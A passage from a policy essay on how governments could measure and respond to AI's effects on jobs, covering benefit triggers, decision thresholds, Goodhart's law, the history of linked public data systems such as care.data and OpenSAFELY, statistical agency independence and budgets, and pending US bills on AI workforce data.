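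In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats released a successor, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, and presented it as preparation for job losses from AI. It keeps an extension of 52 weeks at 8.5 percent unemployment (Blake, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, 2026). It also adds Transition Wages, a programme that would let people "displaced by AI disruption" draw up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). The extended benefits would depend on the unemployment rate, but Transition Wages would require someone to decide why each person lost their job.

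OpenAI also suggested in April 2026 that cash, training and wage insurance (which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job) should expand automatically when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds" (OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*). The summary gives no thresholds and does not name anyone to set them. OpenAI describes the ideas as early and exploratory. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that critics doubted the company's motives and called the plan a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

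Anthropic's (2026) framework uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger, with one set of policies at about 5 percent, another at about 10, and a third if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. Anthropic chose the rate because people understand it and agencies measure it regularly, but it also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and workers' share of national income.

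If unemployment reached about 10 percent, Anthropic would support rules that slow the pace at which firms displace workers. At 0.4 points a year, unemployment would take more than twelve years to rise from 5 percent to 10. A deep recession could cause the same rise within two years even if AI played no part, as the financial crisis did in 2009. The framework therefore risks responding too late to gradual displacement by AI, or mistaking a recession for the effects of AI, unless the wider set of signals can overrule the headline rate. Anthropic also has an interest in how long governments wait before restricting the use of its products.

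Critics object most to conditions that mention AI. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, or expand training fast enough if the effects arrive quickly. OpenAI proposes temporary help for "industry-specific displacement". Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* compares this to Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for workers who lost jobs to imports. That programme's strict eligibility rules kept many people out. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends strengthening support now for people who lose a job "for any reason".

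### Automatic aid or an inquiry

A government can tie benefits to unemployment without knowing what caused it, because a translator who has lost her income needs help whether a chatbot or a recession was responsible. But if the government intends to restrict a technology or withdraw a system from a benefits office, it has to know that the technology did the damage, which an alarm can't establish.

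The cost of a mistake also differs. Let *q* be the probability that an alarm reflects real harm, *L* the cost of waiting if it does, and *W* the cost of acting if it does not. Acting is better than waiting when *q* × *L* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *W*, which means:

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

If a year's delay in helping translators would cost them $60 million, and unneeded aid would waste $20 million, the government should pay when the chance of real harm is above 25 percent. If it is instead considering switching off an AI system that settles claims quickly, and a year's delay would cost $20 million but a needless shutdown $60 million, it should act only above 75 percent. In the earlier example, 8 of every 12.5 alarms were true, or 64 percent, which is enough to justify the aid but not the shutdown. A $1 million inquiry that could prevent the $60 million loss is worth starting when the chance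 of harm is about 2 percent.

This suggests matching each response to the kind of evidence available. An alarm in one occupation or office would start an inquiry with a deadline and access to linked records. A rise in general unemployment would start benefits without waiting for an explanation. Restrictions on AI would require the inquiry's findings. Anthropic proposes a small government unit to track AI through the economy and flag signals that should lead to a response. That unit could also run the inquiries.

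An inquiry can also become an excuse for delay. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), a paper from the research group Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about AI job losses does not justify inaction. In recent downturns Congress "scrambled" to create temporary programmes, according to NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*. Even a timely trigger for benefits achieves little if states can't pay them. During the pandemic many states took months to carry out emergency extensions and made billions of dollars of improper payments, which Anthropic attributes to outdated computer systems.

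Acting on a false alarm can do harm beyond the money spent. Anthropic warns that tax credits for keeping workers on can prop up unproductive firms. It also warns that some measures that help in a short slump could do damage if the demand for labour has fallen for good, since they tie people's income more closely to jobs that are disappearing. The risk of discouraging work may be smaller than people often assume. Anthropic cites research finding that longer unemployment benefits during the Great Recession and the pandemic had little effect on job search.

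### Who sets the thresholds, and who supplies the numbers

Setting a threshold requires a statistical judgement about how large a change the data can distinguish from chance and a political judgement about how large a harm deserves a response. A larger sample does not settle the political judgement. With 500,000 records, for example, an agency could reliably detect a rise of 0.12 points that no government would want to act on.

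The 2025 bill follows roughly this division. Congress would write the percentages into law, the labor secretary would determine the rates, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would have to state in each monthly jobs report whether the half-point trigger was on. Fixing the percentages in advance makes it harder for a government to change them once it sees the figures. It also gives the government a reason to care about the figures, because a tenth of a point, which a few dozen survey answers can add or remove, could decide whether millions of people get another 13 weeks of benefits.

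People tend to distort a measure once money depends on it, which is known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The food-benefit reviewers who learned to lower their states' error rates did this, and aid tied to AI layoffs would invite something similar. New York employers had no reason to tick the automation box on their layoff notices, and for months none did. If a tick entitled their former staff to 26 more weeks of support, employers could soften a layoff at no cost to themselves by ticking the box every time. Recorded AI layoffs would rise sharply without any change in how firms used AI. If the government instead taxed firms for each AI layoff, firms would have a reason to leave the box blank, and the resulting fall in the figure would be just as misleading.

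The best protection is to use figures from people who have no stake in the result, such as total hiring in linked payroll records. An agency can also keep a second measure that no payments depend on, such as a random audit by its own staff, and investigate when the two diverge. It should run the cumulative sums on the second measure too, because the official error rate can fall while the independent one slowly rises.

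## Law, money, independence and public consent

A cumulative sum needs years of unbroken figures, and a study of children's skills needs decades. In that time governments change, budgets shrink and people may stop cooperating. An agency can keep measuring only if the law lets it collect and join records, it has funding every year, politicians do not interfere with the results, and the public is willing to take part.

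### Two American plans that Congress stopped

In 1965 a committee led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles proposed a federal data centre, later known as the National Data Center. Federal agencies held about 600 large datasets on punch cards and computer tapes, and researchers struggled to find them, let alone combine them. The centre would have kept copies of the datasets and linked them for statistical purposes. Its planners treated the project as a problem of storage and indexing and paid little attention to privacy.

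In July 1966 a House subcommittee under Representative Cornelius Gallagher held hearings on the proposed national data centre. Gallagher feared that officials would use it to build a file on every American. The planners replied that they wanted statistics about groups, but no law or technical safeguard held them to that, and matched records can be used for either purpose. In 1968 the full committee advised against any national data bank until the government could guarantee privacy, and the plan was abandoned.

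The opponents had stopped researchers from joining the files, but not investigators. In 1977 the department that ran federal welfare programmes began comparing lists of welfare recipients with the federal payroll to look for fraud. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally required a person's consent before an agency disclosed their record, but it made exceptions, including for "routine uses" that agencies largely defined themselves. The Census Bureau began building its linked job histories only in the late 1990s, though some of the delay came from having to negotiate with each state.

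The next dispute was over college data. Colleges report totals to the federal government, and for years those totals did not show what happened to students who transferred. In 2006 a commission appointed by the education secretary, Margaret Spellings, recommended collecting a record for each student instead. Private colleges and privacy campaigners objected, and in the Higher Education Opportunity Act of 2008 Congress banned any federal database of individual students except those needed to run student aid.

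Because federal law bans a national database of individual student records, data on students and graduates is split among several sources. The government's College Scorecard reports earnings only for graduates who received federal aid. The National Student Clearinghouse, a private non-profit, holds enrolment records for nearly all students. The Census Bureau can link degrees to jobs only where universities or states agree to supply the records, so studies like Orr, Tucker and Warren's work on AI-exposed majors miss everyone who graduated elsewhere. The House voted in 2022 to lift the ban as part of a larger bill, but the provision did not become law.

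### Health records in England

England's care.data programme had the legal authority that the National Data Center lacked. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 allowed a national body to collect records from family doctors without asking patients. The National Health Service (NHS) planned to collect diagnoses, prescriptions and referrals every month, along with each patient's NHS number, date of birth and postcode, and link them to hospital records. Patients could opt out by telling their doctor.

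In January 2014 the NHS began sending every household in England a leaflet about care.data, its programme to collect patient data nationally. The leaflet did not name the programme or include an opt-out form, and in a BBC poll the next month only 29 percent of adults remembered receiving it. The NHS postponed the collection for six months. Days later, newspapers reported that an earlier NHS body had sold hospital records covering 47 million patients to a society of actuaries, who used them to study insurance risks. The national collection never started, and ministers closed the programme in July 2016. By then more than a million people had opted out of sharing their data.

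The NHS tried again in 2021 with a new collection of family doctors' records, but postponed it indefinitely after more than a million people opted out in a single month. Opt-outs continue to affect research even when the plans that prompted them don't go ahead, because they also remove people from other studies that use identifiable NHS records.

A system using the same kind of records has kept public support. When Covid arrived in 2020, a team led by the Oxford researcher Ben Goldacre built OpenSAFELY, which can analyse the records of most people registered with a family doctor in England. The records stay with the companies that already store them for doctors. A researcher writes a program using invented data, the system runs it on the real records, and staff check the totals before releasing them. Anyone can read a log of the programs researchers have run.

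In 2021 three citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who hear evidence over several days, considered three data schemes from the pandemic and were most favourable to OpenSAFELY. Its design addresses the complaints that ended care.data, because nobody receives copies of the data that they could sell, and outsiders can see who is using the data and why. Some of the support probably came from the emergency. The juries also did not consider linking health records to earnings, which a long study of AI would need and which might worry them more.

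### Dismissing the head of a statistical agency

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that American employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and lowered its estimates of job gains in May and June by a combined 258,000. Hours later President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, accusing her without evidence of rigging the data. Axios reported that economists across the political spectrum warned that political interference could undermine confidence in the figures. A commissioner's term is four years, but the president can end it early.

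Many employers in the jobs survey send their payroll figures after the first estimate, so the bureau routinely revises it as the figures arrive. Career staff do the calculations, and the commissioner sees the results only when they are finished. GAO (2026) found that the bureau had met its goals for precision and for the size of revisions from 2020 to 2025, although it relaxed one goal during the pandemic. Users told the auditors that occasional large revisions made the figures less useful for timely decisions.

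The bureau then had no confirmed head for a year. The White House withdrew its first nominee, E.J. Antoni of the conservative Heritage Foundation, who had criticised the bureau. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime bureau economist, in August 2026. No evidence has emerged that anyone altered the figures. The harm so far is to trust, and people disagree about its cause. The acting labor secretary, Keith Sonderling, told Axios that "a lot of people don't trust BLS anymore" and blamed a large downward revision released after the 2024 election.

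Argentina shows what can happen when a government alters official statistics. In early 2007 it removed the official in charge of the consumer price index. For years afterwards official inflation was around 10 percent, while private estimates were often more than twice as high. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina for its inaccurate data, the first such censure of any member. After a change of government at the end of 2015, the statistics office suspended the index for months while it rebuilt its methods. Economists still have no reliable official record of Argentine prices for most of the decade before the suspension.

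Figures on AI could also come under political pressure, especially once benefits depend on them. The Census Bureau has already had to adopt the term "Super Intelligence" in one questionnaire for political reasons. Researchers can account for that change because it was public and the old results remain available, but they could not do so if an official quietly dropped an unwelcome question.

### Using the same records for enforcement

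An executive order of 20 March 2025 directed US agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another. It also gave the labor secretary "unfettered access" to states' unemployment data and payment records, as far as the law allows. The order's stated aim was to stop waste and fraud. Sharing records does help with fraud, because officials who can compare claims can more easily catch someone who claims unemployment benefits in two states under one Social Security number.

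The sharing soon went beyond fraud. In April 2025 the tax authority agreed to help immigration officers find people they wanted to deport. The officers asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the authority supplied about 47,000. In November a federal judge found that the authority had broken the law protecting taxpayers' information and blocked further sharing under that policy. Litigation continued into 2026.

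The danger for statisticians is that people will avoid being recorded. The Census Bureau's matching relies partly on the records of people who pay tax without a Social Security number. If those people stop filing, or employers pay them in cash, they will disappear from linked data, and weighting cannot fully replace them. Researchers could mistake their disappearance for a fall in employment caused by AI.

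Census law forbids the Census Bureau to release answers about individuals, and staff who do so can go to prison. But a later law can lift this protection. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war, and the bureau later gave the Secret Service names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. An agency that promises confidentiality for fifty years therefore depends on future legislatures to keep that promise. It can reduce the risk by storing names separately from the data and destroying details it no longer needs.

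### The price of a long series

Statistical agencies can lose data simply because their budgets don't keep up with costs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $668.0 million, down from $708.5 million in 2026. The 2026 budget was nominally 16 percent larger than the $609 million the bureau had in 2017, but prices rose by about a third over the same period. Its staff fell from the equivalent of 2,019 full-time workers in 2025 to 1,773 in 2026, and the request would leave 1,754. The bureau has already dropped 350 of its producer price indexes and missed some of its accuracy targets as a result.

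The budget request would also suspend the new group of participants for the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which was due to start in 2027, thirty years after the last one. The suspension would save $14.5 million, about 2 percent of the bureau's budget. The bureau says this would avoid deeper cuts elsewhere, but it would also remove the only planned American survey designed to follow young people for decades as AI spreads. Congress can reject the proposal, and for 2026 it gave the bureau $60.5 million more than the administration had requested.

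The bureau plans to protect its main economic indicators, the statistics that a statute requires, and those that current laws use. Surveys without their own statute are therefore vulnerable to cuts whenever money is short. Long-running surveys are especially easy to suspend, because stopping one saves money immediately, while the gap in knowledge appears years later, probably under another government.

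New surveys are not cheap either. A House committee asked what it would cost to measure how much training employers give their staff, which matters if AI takes over the junior work in which people learn. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated $15 million a year, based on a 2018 design, and would first need time and money to consult experts and plan the survey. Fixing an old survey can cost more, as with the $60 million a year for the household survey's parallel test.

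### What governments have ordered or proposed

In a statement accompanying its 2026 budget law, Congress "encourages" the Bureau of Labor Statistics to evaluate AI's effect on the economy, including job losses and job creation. Such statements guide agencies but do not have the force of law. Congress had already asked in 2019 for a strategy to collect data on automation and AI. According to the Office of Rep. Tim Walberg's *Chairman Walberg Leads Bill to Modernize Workforce Data for Age of AI* (2026), the resulting report found that policymakers lacked the data they needed, and there is still no consistent, timely measure of how employers use AI.

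On 5 March 2026 nine members of the U.S. Senate (2026), five Democrats and four Republicans, urged the Labor Department and the Census Bureau to act on the budget statement. They complained that federal data on AI lagged well behind private data, and asked for changes to three existing surveys. The monthly household survey would get occasional extra questions about AI and the tasks people do. The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, which asks employers about vacancies, hiring and departures, would collect the occupations and pay of people who join or leave, and how many hires and layoffs were directly related to AI. The longitudinal survey would get its new group, with questions on AI, although the administration's budget request would suspend that group.

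Senator Mark Kelly (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026*, proposes to strengthen the weak legal footing of such surveys by writing the job openings, time use and longitudinal surveys into law. The bill would also require quarterly AI questions in the Census Bureau's business survey for ten years, and an annual report combining data from several agencies. Kelly's summary gives no cost. A statute would not guarantee money, but it would move the three surveys into the category that the Bureau of Labor Statistics protects first. The bill-tracking site PolicySoup, in *S. 4742 (119th)* (2026), lists the bill as introduced on 10 June and referred to a Senate committee.

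The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act* (2026), or AWARE Act, would amend the 1913 law that requires the Bureau of Labor Statistics to collect "full and complete statistics" on conditions of labour. It would add the use of AI to the subjects covered and give the bureau 18 months to start collecting data on it. The bill sensibly leaves the choice of survey to the bureau, but as drafted it provides no money. A House committee approved it on 25 June by 19 votes to 14, with one Democrat in favour, according to the CHRO Association's *Newly introduced bill would expand data collection on AI job impacts*.

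A third bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would let the Labor Department hire AI experts, track how workers move between affected jobs, and encourage companies to share data on their AI use. It would also make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), which covered a Senate hearing in July. A less noticed part of the U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* deals with ways to give researchers secure access to individual federal records. This access could matter more than the layoff notices, which would again depend on employers naming the cause.

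GovAI counted six bills on AI and work between March 2025 and March 2026, and more have followed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Impact Study Act of 2026* (2026) would order a single study from the Government Accountability Office rather than a continuing series. Any of these bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

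The government's main current project is the Labor Department's AI Workforce Research Hub, which the White House ordered in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The department leads it with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. In April 2026, FedScoop reported, the department's chief innovation officer said the hub was nearly finished and stressed the value of company data that the government had never received before. The government's page, *AI Workforce Hub*, describes a research laboratory that will combine public and private data on jobs, skills, productivity and the use of AI. The hub is based on an executive plan, so a later administration could close it without a vote. A bill drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in April would give it a basis in law.

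Some states want to make reporting compulsory. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce. In late August supporters were still calling on the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

For several years, European Union law has required member states to run yearly surveys of technology use that cover AI. The EU's statistics office, Eurostat, publishes the results. In 2025, 20 percent of EU firms with ten or more staff used AI, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier, and about a third of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI. The surveys do not follow the same people over time, but the figures are comparable across 27 countries.

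Britain has put more effort into recording the government's own systems. Since 2024 central departments have had to publish standard descriptions of the algorithms that influence decisions about the public. Compliance was poor at first, with only 33 records online by January 2025. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to register the high-risk systems they use, including those that help decide benefit claims. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027.

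### How the measures match the harms

| Measure | Latest known status | Displacement | Dependence | Degraded services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 budget statement | In effect, not binding | Yes | No | No |
| AI Workforce Research Hub | Nearly finished, April 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| AI questions in the time use survey | Planned for January 2027 | Partly | Partly | No |
| AI DATA Act | In Senate committee | Yes | Partly | No |
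| AWARE Act | Approved by House committee | Yes | No | No |
| PREPARE Act | Senate hearing, July 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Eurostat surveys | Running | AI use only | AI use only | No |
| British algorithm records | Running | No | No | Lists systems |
| EU register of high-risk systems | Duties may be delayed | No | No | Lists systems |

Most of the measures concern jobs, partly because Congress can add questions to surveys the labour agencies already run. No agency is responsible for testing whether adults can still write or diagnose without AI. The time use questions come closest to measuring dependence on AI, because they will cover AI use both at work and outside it. The AI DATA Act would help only by protecting the survey that includes these questions.

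None of the measures in the table would show how often AI makes a public office wrongly refuse someone. The cheapest improvement in the United States would probably be to add a field recording AI use to the unemployment audit forms. Investigators would need some training, but no new survey would be needed, provided that states' case files recorded which decisions involved AI.

Witnesses at the July hearing raised a further gap. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce organisation in Indianapolis, said the greatest long-term risk was disruption of the career paths through which workers gain experience. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, which promotes skills-based hiring, warned that firms could lose their source of future supervisors. This harm lies between displacement and dependence, and layoff counts would not capture it. The new group in the longitudinal survey could show it if Congress funds the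 interviews.

### Old surveys or new ones

Supporters of adding questions to existing surveys cite their established baselines and lower cost. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests asking three questions each month in the household survey, on whether people use generative AI at work, how often, and whether their employer provides it. Researchers could then compare AI use with employment and pay in the same data, without a new survey. In *Getting AI's Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data*, Kertai (2026) also prefers expanding surveys to placing new reporting duties on businesses. Kertai writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include technology companies.

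Existing surveys have limited room for new questions. About 7,000 to 8,000 businesses answer the job openings survey each month, and the Foundation for American Innovation argues that asking them for the occupation and pay of everyone who joins or leaves would burden them and could reduce the number that reply. A fall in replies has seriously harmed Britain's labour force survey. The foundation would instead add occupations to the wage records that employers already send to the states. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, made the same proposal at the hearing. She also asked for a quicker count of people starting to work for themselves, whom those records miss.

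Supporters of new collections can answer that nobody designed the old ones for this purpose. The AWARE Act lists six things that current labour surveys cannot measure well or quickly, including the use of AI within jobs, changes in tasks, and retraining. Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center also urged the senators to set standard definitions so that surveys "compare apples to apples". Such definitions are easier to set in a new survey than across a dozen old questionnaires.

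Whether to extend an existing survey or start a new one depends on the harm. For displacement, adding a few questions to an existing survey and linking the answers to payroll records would be more useful in the next five years than a new survey that begins after hiring has already changed. For dependence, existing surveys offer little to build on, because a test of unaided skill takes longer than the five minutes of extra questions that the time use survey allows. That work needs a new study, ideally with a budget fixed for many years, though the savings proposed for the youth survey suggest that such a budget would be hard to defend.

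### One database or many

The administration wants to merge the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis within the Commerce Department. It expects lower costs, better data and fewer forms for businesses. One real problem is that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics keep separate lists of American employers. Congress allowed them to share business data in 2002, but tax law still prevents the Bureau of Labor Statistics from seeing much of the Census Bureau's list, which draws on tax files. A firm can therefore appear differently in the two agencies' figures, which makes it harder to join a survey from one to payroll data from the other.

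Merging the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would not by itself change the tax law. It would put two of the main sources on American jobs under one department, so a single dismissal or budget cut could affect both. Economists can now partly check the labour bureau's surveys against the Census Bureau's linked wage records. They could lose part of that check if one official controlled the staff, methods and timing of both.

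Supporters of central data can point to Denmark, where permanent registers let researchers answer in months questions that take Americans years. A permanent store also makes it easier to keep definitions consistent and study small groups. Critics reply, as Gallagher did in 1966, that a store built for research can later serve other purposes. A leak from a single store would also expose everything. Yet keeping files apart is weaker protection than it seems, since the order of March 2025 showed that a president can issue instructions to join them.

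A compromise is to join records only for an approved study and then delete the joined file. A federal commission recommended this in 2017, when it proposed a National Secure Data Service that would link data without becoming a data warehouse. In 2022 Congress authorised $9 million a year for five years to test the idea. To be useful for tracking AI's effects, the service would have to keep the linking codes permanently, because without them it could not find the same people again in 2040. A separate office could hold the codes and no other information about anyone, and the service could delete the rest.

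OpenSAFELY leaves records where they are and sends researchers' programs to them. This is harder when a study needs wages from one department, school marks from another and health records from a third, because someone has to combine them, at least briefly. The law could allow records to be combined only for named purposes and forbid any use against an individual. If the agency published each project, as OpenSAFELY does, outsiders could check whether it was keeping to those limits.
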